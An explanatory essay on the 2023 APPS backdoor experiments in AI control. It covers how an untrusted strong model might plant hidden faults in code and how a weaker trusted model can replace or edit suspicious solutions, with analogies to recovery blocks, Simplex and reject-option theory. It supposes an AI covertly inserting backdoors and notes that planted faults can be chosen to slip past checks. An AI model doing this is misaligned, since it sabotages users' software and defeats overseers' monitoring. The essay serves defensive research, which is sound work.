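# Replacing or editing a strong model's code with a weaker trusted model's: the background to the 2023 APPS backdoor experiments

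## The question behind the 2023 experiments

The strongest large language models write programs that many of their users could not have written and cannot easily check. Software engineers have long relied on tests to find honest mistakes. A deliberate fault is harder to catch, because whoever plants it can put it where the tests are unlikely to reach. If a user has a strong model that might plant such faults and a weaker model that seems safe to rely on, what can the user do?

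In 2023 AI safety researchers studied this question experimentally. They had a strong language model write solutions to exercises from APPS, a public collection of programming problems, and some of the solutions contained hidden faults. They then tested whether a weaker model could make the output safe by replacing or editing the solutions that looked suspicious. The sections below explain what such a scheme depends on. They do not cover strategies for getting faults past inspection or the scores of each protocol (a set of rules for combining the two models).

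### A program that passes its tests

One APPS problem gives a string of digits from 1 to 9 and asks how many of its substrings (unbroken runs of digits) are even numbers. For 1234 the answer is six: 2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234. A number is even exactly when its last digit is even, so a fast program can go through the string once and add up the positions of the even digits. In 1234 these are positions two and four, which add up to six.

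Suppose that a strong model returns this quick program with one extra line, which makes it print a wrong total whenever the string starts with a particular run of ten digits. Suppose also that the program passes all 18 APPS tests for the problem. There are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible ten-digit openings, so 18 long strings drawn at random would have roughly a one in 190 million chance of exposing the fault. Real test writers do not choose their tests at random, but they cannot know which ten digits to try, so the test results do not distinguish this program from a sound one.

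A wrong total in a practice exercise is harmless, but in a program that checks passwords or approves payments, a line of the same form could let in anyone who has the ten digits. Security engineers call such a hidden way around a system's normal checks a backdoor. In the 2023 experiments, the word has the somewhat broader meaning of a deliberate fault that leaves a program working normally except on rare inputs that its author knows.

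In this research, the untrusted model is the stronger model, whose code may contain deliberate faults. Researchers call it untrusted because they can't be sure it is safe, though it may be harmless. The trusted model is a weaker one that they assume does not plant faults, although it makes honest mistakes, possibly many, so "trusted" describes its intent rather than its skill. The assumption is acceptable largely because the model is weak. A model that struggles to solve a problem at all seems unlikely to solve it and also hide a working backdoor in the solution. This argument is plausible but doesn't prove the assumption, and any claim about the safety of the final output depends on that assumption.

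### Replacing and editing

Suppose the program about even substrings comes under suspicion. One response, called defer-to-trusted, is to discard it and use the trusted model's own solution instead. That solution might resemble one that a weak model has already written for this problem. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, includes an answer from a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The program cuts out every substring in turn and checks whether it is even. It passed all 18 tests, but it is inefficient. A string of 1,000 digits has 500,500 substrings to check, while the quick program needs only 1,000 steps.

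If the assumption about the trusted model holds, deferring to that model removes the backdoor completely, but it also discards whatever the stronger model did well. Here the only loss is speed. On a harder problem, the trusted model may have no working solution, and the user would then get a program that does not work in place of one that works on nearly every input.

Trusted editing means having the trusted model rewrite the suspicious parts of a solution and keep the rest. In the example, it would delete the line with the ten digits and leave the single pass along the string. This is attractive because the trusted model does not need to be able to solve the problem, only to recognise what does not belong in the solution. But that can also be difficult, because programs for this sort of exercise are full of constants that look arbitrary but are not. For example, another APPS problem asks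 for the remainder when the number of certain pairs of arrays is divided by 1,000,000,007. An editor that deletes this number breaks a correct program, while one that has learned to leave such numbers alone may also leave a trigger in place. Whether editing works better than replacing is therefore an empirical question, which depends on how much better weak models are at repairing a program than at writing one.

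Either method can be judged by its usefulness, the share of problems that the final output solves, and its safety, the share of planted faults that do not reach the final output. Accepting everything from the untrusted model gives all of that model's usefulness and no safety, while using only the trusted model gives complete safety, by assumption, but only the weaker model's usefulness. Choosing between the two models at random for each problem can give any mixture in between, depending on the odds used. A method that inspects solutions and acts on the suspicious ones is therefore worthwhile only if it does better than random choice.

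The conflict between the two measures also arises outside programming. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists what the operator of an AI system can do on finding a risky output: log it, flag it, filter or modify it, shut the system down or trigger a failsafe. The report also lists, as an open challenge for policymakers, that stronger safeguards may reduce a system's performance or usefulness. In those terms, trusted editing modifies an output, and defer-to-trusted is a failsafe that still gives the user something.

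Other researchers have used weak models for a different purpose, to train strong ones. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) starts from the question of how weak supervisors can control models much smarter than they are. In its experiments, a weak model labels examples and a strong model trains on those labels. In one case, a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. The strong models outperformed their supervisors, and the paper's explanation is that a supervisor only needs to draw out what the strong model can already do, not teach it anything new.

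The method in *Aligner* (2024) is closer to editing. A small model rewrites a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model is then trained on the rewritten versions. This training improved Llama 2 models in every scenario tried, but the results did not completely surpass the strong models' original abilities, and helpfulness in particular suffered. This is mild evidence that correction by a weaker model can reduce performance even without deception. It does not bear directly on backdoors, because neither paper includes a strong model that plants faults on purpose. Both papers also use the weak model to change the strong model's behavior through training, whereas replacing and editing change only its output.

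### What APPS contains

APPS stands for Automated Programming Progress Standard. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its 10,000 problems from websites where programmers share exercises, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces; an appendix also lists CodeChef, HackerRank and LeetCode. They dropped problems that depend on pictures, removed duplicates, and spent six months cleaning up the rest. Each problem has a description in ordinary English, averaging 293 words, along with tests and usually solutions by human programmers. There are 232,421 solutions, about 23 per problem, with an average length of 18 lines.

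Some problems give the first line of a function, which must return the answer. Others give no code, and the program has to read its input and print its output, as in a programming contest.

The collection has 5,000 problems for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The benchmark's makers sorted the problems into three levels of difficulty based on the websites' own ratings. For instance, Kattis problems rated below 3 are introductory, and those rated above 5 are competition level.

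| Level | Problems in all | In the test half | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 3,639 | 1,000 | Count the vowels in a string |
| Interview | 5,000 | 3,000 | Name the winner of a subtraction game under perfect play |
| Competition | 1,361 | 1,000 | Tasks of the standard set at the International Olympiad in Informatics |

The subtraction game is an example of a middle-level problem. Two players, Mahmoud and Ehab, start from a whole number and take turns subtracting from it. Mahmoud moves first and may subtract only even numbers, Ehab may subtract only odd ones, and whoever cannot move loses. If the starting number is even, Mahmoud subtracts all of it and wins. If it is odd, Mahmoud either has no move or leaves an odd number, which Ehab then subtracts in full. A correct program therefore only has to check whether the starting number is even, and the only difficulty is seeing why.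 Three fifths of the test half is at this level, so a score over the whole test half depends more on interview problems than on the other two kinds.

A test in APPS is an input paired with the correct output. The benchmark has 131,777 tests, with an average of 21.2 per problem in the test half and about five per problem in the training half. This imbalance is deliberate, because the marking has to be reliable in the test half. Even there, some problems have only two tests, and a wrong program can occasionally pass both. This weakness is examined in the section on what passing the tests shows.

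Hendrycks and colleagues score programs in two ways. The test case average is the fraction of tests passed on each problem, averaged over all the problems. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test. If the programs for four problems with 20 tests each pass 20, 19, 15 and 0 tests, the test case average is 67.5 percent and strict accuracy is 25 percent. The gap was also large for the best model in the 2021 paper, which passed about 15 percent of the tests on introductory problems and fully solved about 4 percent of the problems.

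The average is useful when models are so weak that almost no program passes every test, as in 2021, but it overstates how well programs work. In the subtraction game, a program that always prints "Mahmoud" passes every test with an even starting number without solving the problem. Usefulness, as defined above, corresponds to strict accuracy.

### Why short graded programs suit the experiment

To compare ways of replacing or editing solutions, an experimenter has to judge the untrusted model's program, the trusted model's program and every edited version for each problem, and do so again whenever the rules change. With tests, a computer can do this in moments, and no person has to read the code. Generating the programs was also cheap, even early on. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-3, then among the largest language models, on all 5,000 test problems at roughly 500 dollars.

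Most other kinds of writing can't be graded this reliably. Researchers often grade generated text by its resemblance to a human reference, using a measure called BLEU. The APPS paper tried BLEU on programs, with poor results. The smallest GPT-2 model received a higher BLEU score on competition problems than on introductory ones (30.2 against 26.8), although it solved 1 percent of the introductory problems and none of the competition ones. In an experiment on backdoors, grading by resemblance would be misleading, because a program with a backdoor may differ from a sound one by a single line.

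Tests measure only usefulness, however. The program with the ten-digit trigger has perfect strict accuracy, and an experimenter who saw only the test results would count it a success. Measuring safety requires separate information about where the faults are. Nobody has that information for ordinary software, but in this artificial setting an experimenter who asks a model for a backdoor can also ask for the input that triggers it. The experimenter can then run the final program and a human solution on that input and compare the results to see whether the backdoor is still there.

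Short programs are also more practical to work with. Even a modest language model can process an 18-line program all at once, and writing a replacement from scratch is a small job. The problems are also independent, so discarding one solution doesn't affect the next, whereas a replacement function in a large application has to fit the code around it. The range of difficulty matters too, because an experiment on deferring to the trusted model would be pointless if that model solved every problem, and nearly so if it solved none.

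In some respects, these conveniences make the scheme look better than it would in ordinary use. A short program has few places to hide a fault, and working software rarely comes with a complete statement of what it should do. The problems also came from public websites, often with solutions attached, so a model may have seen them in training. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this possibility for their own models and argued that memory could not account for all of the scores, because success fell as the problems became harder. That argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out some memorised answers. If the trusted model reproduces a solution from its training data, a test of defer-to-trusted will understate how much performance deferring would lose on a program that nobody has written before.

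## Fallback and correction in safety engineering since the 1970s

Since the 1970s, engineers have paired capable software that they cannot fully check with something simpler that can take over or correct it. The flight software that best saves fuel and gives a smooth ride, for example, is usually too complex to verify. Defer-to-trusted and trusted editing each closely resemble one of these engineering methods, but the methods' guarantees depend on conditions that a computer program mostly does not meet.

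### Recovery blocks

One of the earliest of these methods is the recovery block, which a group at Newcastle introduced in 1975, as Randell and Xu recount in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (2025). A recovery block has a primary module that does a job in the normal way, one or more alternate modules that do it differently, and an acceptance test for the result. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, describes how the parts work together:

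1. The computer runs the primary module and saves the old value of anything outside the module that it changes.
2. The computer applies the acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program carries on and ignores the alternates.
3. If the result fails, or the module crashes or runs out of time, the computer restores the saved values and runs the first alternate, whose result has to pass the same test.
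4. If every alternate fails, the whole block has failed, and any larger recovery block around it tries its own next alternate.

Restoring the old values removes everything the primary module did, so nobody has to work out what went wrong in it. Defer-to-trusted has the same advantage, because a user who discards a suspicious program doesn't need to know whether the odd line in it was a backdoor.

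An alternate is usually slower or simpler than the primary module, and it may do less. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a block has to add an item to a list. If two methods of adding it fail, the next alternate leaves the list unchanged and warns that the item is lost. An older release of the software can also serve as an alternate. NASA staff had suggested this for flight control. Developers could permanently keep the first version of a program, which would be simple and validated at great expense, as the alternate and use each improved version only as the primary module. The airline would get the better ride and fuel economy of the new version without giving up the reliability of the old one.

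The weak point is the acceptance test. Melliar-Smith gives the example of a block that sorts a list of numbers. Its test checks that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed, which takes less computation than checking that they are the same numbers. If the list is 6, 1, 2 and the module returns 3, 3, 3, the wrong answer passes because it is in order and still adds up to nine. Wrong acceptances are harder to find than wrong rejections, because only rejections appear in a log for an engineer to investigate.

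Melliar-Smith also estimated how much the quality of the test matters. Suppose a module gives a wrong result with probability *f*, and the test misses a wrong result with probability *g*. If errors are rare and the module and the test fail independently, a wrong result gets through a single block with probability about *f* × *g*. With *f* at 1 in 100 and *g* at 1 in 10, that is 1 in 1,000, ten times better than the module alone. Adding more fallbacks after the first hardly changes this figure, so improving the test helps more.

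Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. If engineers misunderstand the task, the same mistake may appear in the primary module, the alternates and the test, and a recovery block does not protect against it. If such shared errors occur with probability *F*, the total probability of failure becomes about *fg* + *F*. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks alone would not make flight-control software reliable enough. Thorough testing before use removes most of the independent faults, so a large proportion of the remaining faults are shared.

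A planted fault is a worse case than either, because someone who knows roughly what the test checks can choose a fault that it will miss. For that fault, *g* may be close to one, and the block then gives almost no protection, even if the same test catches nine out of ten accidental faults.

### The Simplex architecture

A recovery block works only if the computer can tell a good result from a bad one. For the controller of a moving machine this is often impossible, because no quick test can show that a particular rudder movement, for example, is right. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed an easier check, which is whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. His design, the Simplex architecture, is best known from the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It was originally meant to let engineers safely upgrade control systems while they were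 running, a problem Sha had worked on for years, for instance in Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi's *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes Simplex more generally as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) describes the three main parts of Simplex. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine and can be as complex as its designers like, because nobody has to verify it. The high-assurance controller is simple and less capable, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine stable. The decision logic, which they must also verify, monitors the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and chooses which controller is in charge.

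The condition for switching to the backup depends on what the backup can do. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define the recoverable region as the set of states from which the backup is guaranteed to recover. The decision logic switches when the state is about to leave this region, because after that the backup might not be able to recover. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, would leave the complex controller in control until then, so Simplex may carry out a poor command as long as the machine can recover from it.

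The high-performance controller can take over again only when the machine is in a state where that controller's next command is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of Simplex that returns control as soon as the controller proposes a command that passes the safety check, even if its previous command failed. Engineers can also repair the controller before it regains control. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies Simplex to small power grids where a neural network controls the voltage, and adds a module that retrains the network while the backup is in charge.

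Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle in use. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years and which engineers understood well. Under the normal controller, the 777 is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

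### Switches and filters

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, a group of methods that monitor a system while it operates and override unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes two main families, switches and filters. A switch, such as Simplex, replaces the primary controller's command with one from a backup controller. A filter (in full, an active set invariance filter) changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires, usually by choosing the safe command that differs least from it.

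Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away and needs 20 metres to stop. A safety system checks the car every half second, and the driver has just pressed the accelerator. If the car holds its speed, it will cover 10 metres before the next check and have just enough room left to stop. If it speeds up at all, it will hit the wall. A switch brakes immediately, and the car stops 10 metres short. A filter cancels the acceleration but lets the car hold its speed until the next check, and then brakes.

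Both methods require predicting whether a failure can still be avoided, as well as checking whether one has already happened. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can avoid breaking a rule in future. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time. A runtime assurance system has to act at the edge of the safe set, while the controller can still prevent a violation.

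Defer-to-trusted corresponds to the switch, since the trusted model's solution entirely replaces the suspicious one, while trusted editing corresponds to the filter because it tries to remove the danger and leave the rest unchanged. Filters are attractive because they preserve more of the primary controller's performance than switches do, and editing, if it works, similarly preserves more of the stronger model's skill.

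Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with a rescue by such a system. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio, but the pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been on these jets for less than two years, detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

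In Simplex terms, the pilot was the high-performance controller, and the roll and pull-up were the backup. The manoeuvre would be useless for flying a mission, but it works when the only aim is to miss the ground. The system did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious, and it would have acted the same way if the pilot had been distracted or had dived on purpose.

The main strength of runtime assurance is that it works regardless of why the primary controller fails. The guarantee depends on a verified backup, a state that sensors can measure, and a safe region worked out in advance. If all of these are in place, the system stays safe whatever the primary controller does. Engineers can also replace the primary controller with a more complex one without repeating the verification. In the work on power grids, simulations showed that the grid also stayed safe under adversarial attacks.

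The guarantee, however, depends on the accuracy of the engineers' model of the machine. Wang and colleagues point out that physical damage can change how a machine responds to commands, so a safe region calculated for the undamaged machine may become wrong. If a cart's damaged wheels add friction, for example, the backup may no longer be able to recover from states that used to be safe. Their design therefore adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from the model and switches to a more robust backup when the estimate gets too large.

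### An unverified backup and learned controllers

Engineers cannot always verify a backup either, especially if it is itself a neural network. Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, instead checks the backup's plans while the system runs. At each step, the high-performance controller proposes one command, and the backup extends it into a sequence meant to end somewhere safe, such as a car parked at the side of the road. A decision module then simulates this plan. If the plan is safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

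The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, whatever the two controllers do. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a module that rejected every new plan would also be safe. They therefore also prove that the decision module always accepts the high-performance controller's commands if that controller proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, and the backup and the decision module are as good as they can be.

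In one test, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided when the networks controlled them alone, but with Black-Box Simplex all 15 crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart. However, the module needs an accurate model of the system and enough computing time to run simulations at every step.

Researchers have become more willing to include learned components in such designs. In 1983 Melliar-Smith excluded systems that could determine their own goals, arguing that nobody understood them well enough to consider their reliability. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex design for vehicles and robots that use large language models and similar systems. If a runtime monitor detected unsafe behaviour by the learned controller, a verified controller would take over or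 a shield would block the unsafe commands. The large models would help with perception and planning but would not control the vehicle directly, and other tools would check their output wherever engineers can formally specify what counts as correct. The paper is a research agenda and offers no evidence yet of how well the whole design works.

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a method for designing backup controllers that can keep a system safe from as many states as possible and promptly return it to normal. A backup that works from more states lets the primary controller run longer without unnecessary interruptions. The method applies to a class of systems with fairly simple mathematics and does not address learned controllers.

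### How far the comparison with code holds

The biggest difference is that a program has no measurable safe region. An aircraft approaches the ground gradually, and instruments show how close it is. The program with the ten-digit trigger gives the right total for one string and a wrong total for the next, with nothing to measure in between. The 2023 scheme uses a suspicion score in place of the distance to the ground, but the score is only a reader's estimate from the code. Engineers can calculate the altitude below which an F-16 can no longer pull out of a dive, but choosing a suspicion threshold is a different kind of problem because nobody can calculate the score above which a program is dangerous.

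The timing of the check also matters. A recovery block tests the result every time the program runs, so a complete test would catch a backdoor when it was triggered. Sha's own version of the sorting example also checks every run. A small verified component lets a fast, unverified sorting program rearrange the items but not change, add or remove any, and then checks that they are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow, verified program does the sorting. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so a wrong output such as 3, 3, 3 is impossible. APPS tests, by contrast, run a program on sample inputs beforehand, so they miss a backdoor whose trigger is not among those inputs.

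Few problems are as easy to check as sorting. To confirm the number of even substrings in a string of digits, a computer more or less has to count them again. Comparing the quick program's total with that of a slow program that checks every substring would expose the backdoor whenever it was triggered, but a user willing to wait for the slow program would not need the quick one. Melliar-Smith thought it realistic to expect that an acceptance test would often take about as much work as the calculation it checks.

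Editing loses more of the engineering guarantee than replacing does. A filter chooses only among commands known to be safe, so staying close to the original command does no harm. The theory behind filters does not carry over to editing, because an editor has no list of safe programs to choose from and a small change to a program's text can greatly change its behaviour, as with the constant 1,000,000,007. An edited program also still contains code from the untrusted model, whereas with defer-to-trusted all the code comes from the trusted model, just as all the commands come from the backup after a switch.

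Even defer-to-trusted has a weaker basis than Simplex. The Boeing 777's secondary controller had been proven over decades of service, while confidence in the trusted model rests only on an assumption about its intent. The model's unintentional mistakes count as lost usefulness rather than lost safety. That is reasonable for practice exercises, but in an aircraft a backup that fails by accident is as dangerous as one that fails on purpose.

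Backdoors also become harder to find as the untrusted model gets stronger, because the trusted model has to understand the untrusted model's code, and longer or cleverer code is harder to understand. The ground-collision system, by contrast, monitors the aircraft and can ignore how the pilot thinks, so a more sophisticated pilot does not make its task harder.

Code has one practical advantage over aircraft because a program does nothing until someone runs it. A user can take hours to inspect it and can discard it with no damage to repair. The collision-avoidance system had seconds to act, and no flight controller can undo a movement the aircraft has already made.

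## How a suspicion threshold trades usefulness for safety

No calculation can supply the suspicion threshold, so a user has to choose it by comparing what is lost by acting with what is lost by doing nothing. Engineers first studied this kind of choice in machines that read printed characters, which can pass a smudged letter to a clerk instead of guessing.

### The reject rule

Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the best balance of the three. Suppose the machine gives a letter a 70 percent probability of being an O and a 30 percent probability of being a Q. The penalty is 1 for a wrong reading and 0.2 for asking the clerk. Guessing O carries an average penalty of 0.3, so the machine should ask the clerk. In general, if *p* is the probability of the most likely answer and *ε* is the penalty for rejecting, the machine should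 reject whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *ε*. In this example, it should reject every letter for which *p* is below 80 percent.

This is now called Chow's rule, after his later paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The paper also shows that if the machine's probabilities are accurate, its error rate can be calculated from how much it rejects at each threshold. For instance, among 100 letters for which *p* is 75 percent, about 25 readings would be wrong, so rejecting all 100 prevents about 25 errors but loses about 75 correct readings.

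It is hard to choose a value for the cost *ε* when errors and rejections do different kinds of harm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider two ways to avoid this. A user can set the highest tolerable error rate among accepted answers and accept as many as possible, or set the share of answers to accept and minimize the errors among them. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same policy as Chow's rule, which accepts answers whose expected loss is below a threshold and rejects those above it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers the similar case in which rejected inputs can be processed only at a limited rate. Replacing the most suspicious 10 percent of programs is a policy of this type.

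When programs tie at the threshold, the user may have to choose randomly which of them to flag. If 8 percent of programs have a suspicion score of 10 and another 4 percent have a score of 9, flagging exactly 10 percent means flagging every program that scored 10 and a random half of those that scored 9.

Franc and colleagues show that the score only has to rank cases correctly from lowest expected loss to highest, so it doesn't have to be a probability. A language model's rating of a program from 1 to 10 can therefore serve as a suspicion score even if nobody knows how much risk a 7 represents.

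It is a more serious problem if the scores rank cases in the wrong order. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly. If a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, a single threshold accepts too much of the first and rejects too much of the second, and moving it cannot correct both. They propose a separate threshold for each class. They tested this on images of farmland near Feltwell in the UK, where two classifiers labelled each pixel as one of five classes, such as carrots or bare soil. At rejection rates of up to 20 percent, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, and five thresholds can fit the data more closely than one, so the results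 probably overstate the gain.

The same problem could easily arise with code. A reader who distrusts the constant 1,000,000,007 will give high suspicion scores to correct solutions for the many counting problems that use it. Raising the threshold enough to accept those solutions would also let through backdoors in other kinds of programs.

### When the fallback can also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, as if the clerk were equally reliable on every letter. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops this assumption. In its example, a model that detects melanoma has low confidence on a rare form without pigment, but the doctor who would take over is even worse at recognising that form. The model should still give its own answer. Madras and colleagues call their approach learning to defer, because the system learns which cases to hand over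 based partly on how well the other party would do.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the average loss of the combined system as follows:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in the APPS scheme |
|---|---|---|
| x | The input | A programming problem, with the untrusted model's solution |
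| y | The correct answer | Correct behaviour on every input |
| h(x) | The classifier's answer | The untrusted model's program |
| m | The expert's answer | The trusted model's program |
| r(x) | The decision: 0 to keep the classifier's answer, 1 to defer | 1 if the suspicion score is above the threshold |
| ℓ, ℓ_exp | The loss from using the classifier's answer or the expert's | The harm done by a program that fails or has a backdoor |
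| 1{…} | Equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise | The same |
| E | The average over all cases | The average over all problems |

In each case, one of the two terms is zero, so the only loss is that of whichever party gives the final answer. If ℓ_exp is constant, the formula reduces to Chow's problem.

If every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and every right answer carries none, the best rule is to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier on that input. If the classifier is 60 percent likely to be right and the expert 50 percent, the system should keep the classifier's answer, even though 60 percent is not much confidence. If asking the expert adds its own penalty, the expert's advantage must be at least as large as that penalty. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and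 Zhong, 2024) allows for this with a deferral cost of *α* times the expert's error plus *β*, where *β* can represent the computing needed to run a large model.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, an expert classifies one group of cases perfectly, and the classifier can draw only a straight line between categories. A line fitted to all the cases is likely to separate the categories poorly in both groups, while a line fitted only to the group that the expert does not cover separates them well there. The APPS scheme lacks this advantage because the trusted and untrusted models are both fixed, and the user can choose only the rule for switching between them.

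### Several experts and limited budgets

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the method to multiple experts. Each expert has its own cost for each input, and the system should choose the one with the lowest expected cost. They cover both the case where the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together and the two-stage case, where the classifier is already fixed and becomes one of the experts. The two-stage case is closer to the APPS scheme, where a user can treat accepting, editing and replacing a program as three experts.

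The deferral loss jumps whenever a decision changes, so computers cannot minimise it efficiently and instead minimise a smoother substitute. The main contribution of Mao and colleagues is a set of substitutes with a new guarantee. If some rule of the chosen type makes no mistakes, minimising the substitute will find such a rule. Earlier substitutes for several experts lacked this guarantee when the costs depended on the experts' errors. Training with several experts still has difficulties. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) finds that common substitutes give extra weight to examples that several experts get right. An example with three correct experts can have four times the influence of one with none, although the choice of expert matters less when several are correct.

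Training also requires many expert queries, because the usual methods query every expert on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that queries at most one expert per example, and is more likely to do so when the deferral rules still under consideration differ in how they treat that expert. In the paper's experiments, this matched the standard method's accuracy with less than 40 percent of the queries. The method reduces queries only during training and doesn't limit how often the finished system defers.

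*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts who can handle only so many cases at once during use, so the downside of deferring a case depends on how busy they are. If people review suspicious programs, a long queue is therefore a reason to raise the threshold. A trusted model can usually write as many replacements as the user wants, and the main drawback of relying on it is that its programs work less often.

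### A weaker fallback

Unlike the APPS scheme, which falls back on a weaker model, most of this research assumes that the other party is better in some way. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) describe passing uncertain answers to "more specialized or advanced pre-trained models", and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) gives "a human expert or a better ML model" as examples of who might take over.

A weaker fallback can still help if it makes mistakes on different cases from the stronger model. Madras and colleagues tested this by predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend, based on their records. Their simulated decision-maker had some information that the model lacked, but they reversed its predictions for defendants below the average age with a probability of 30 percent, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best systems that learned to defer were more accurate than either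 the model or the decision-maker alone, because they deferred more often in the group where the decision-maker was reliable. However, the decision-maker's extra information was part of the reason for deferring to it, and a trusted model generally has no information about a programming problem that a stronger model lacks.

A user who only wanted to solve problems would therefore rarely defer to the trusted model. Deferring can still be worthwhile because it avoids the harm of a backdoor, which ordinary test scores leave out. Suppose the untrusted model solves a share *a* of the problems and the trusted model solves a share *b*. Let *H* be the harm of one backdoor, measured in solved problems, and let *s* be the probability that a particular program has one. Accepting the program is worth *a* − *sH* on average and replacing it is worth *b*, so the user should replace it when *sH* is greater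 than *a* − *b*. If *a* is 70 percent, *b* is 40 percent and *H* is 10, the threshold is a 3 percent chance of a backdoor, so the user should replace even a program that is 95 percent likely not to have one.

Few users could give a value for *H*, and a suspicion score does not directly give *s*. It is easier to choose the share of programs to replace and then measure the resulting usefulness and safety.

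### Usefulness when a share of the programs is replaced

Suppose the user replaces a share *q* of the programs. The untrusted model supplies the other 1 − *q* and solves a share *a* of those problems, while the trusted model solves a share *b* of the rest. Usefulness is therefore:

U = (1 − q)a + qb

This equals *a* − *q*(*a* − *b*). If *a* is 70 percent and *b* is 40 percent, replacing an additional 1 percent of the programs lowers usefulness by 0.3 percentage points.

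The formula assumes that suspicion is unrelated to correctness, so that each model does as well on the flagged problems as on the others. Otherwise, the loss is *q* times the gap between the two models' accuracy on the flagged problems. Suppose the user flags 10 percent of the programs. If these are clumsy programs, only half of which work, and the trusted model still solves 40 percent of those problems, replacing the programs lowers accuracy by one point instead of the three the formula gives. If they are long solutions to hard problems, of which the untrusted model solves 60 percent and the trusted model only 5 percent, accuracy falls by 5.5 points. The second case is a real danger, since a weak model may rate code as suspicious simply because it cannot follow it. Deferred cases can also be unrepresentative in ordinary learning to defer. *Too Much of the Same* reports that systems may defer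 some classes disproportionately, especially after training on unbalanced data.

The formula also assumes that planted faults are rare. A threshold flags some share of the faulty programs and some share of the sound ones, and *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* notes that these two rates completely describe a classifier's performance at that threshold. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs have planted faults, and the 100 most suspicious include 6 of them. The other 94 are sound, so almost all of the lost usefulness comes from replacing sound programs. If half of the 1,000 programs had faults, catching 60 percent of them would mean flagging at least 300 programs. An experimenter who plants faults in many programs should therefore set the threshold using sound programs, or *q* will be a poor guide to ordinary use.

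### Replacing compared with editing

The following numbers are invented. As before, the untrusted model solves 70 percent of the problems and the trusted model solves 40 percent. The most suspicious 10 percent of the programs contain 60 percent of the planted faults. Replacing these programs removes those faults, so safety is 60 percent, and usefulness is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 percent. Replacing programs at random would achieve the same safety only if 60 percent of them were replaced, and usefulness would then be 52 percent, 15 percentage points lower than with the suspicion score.

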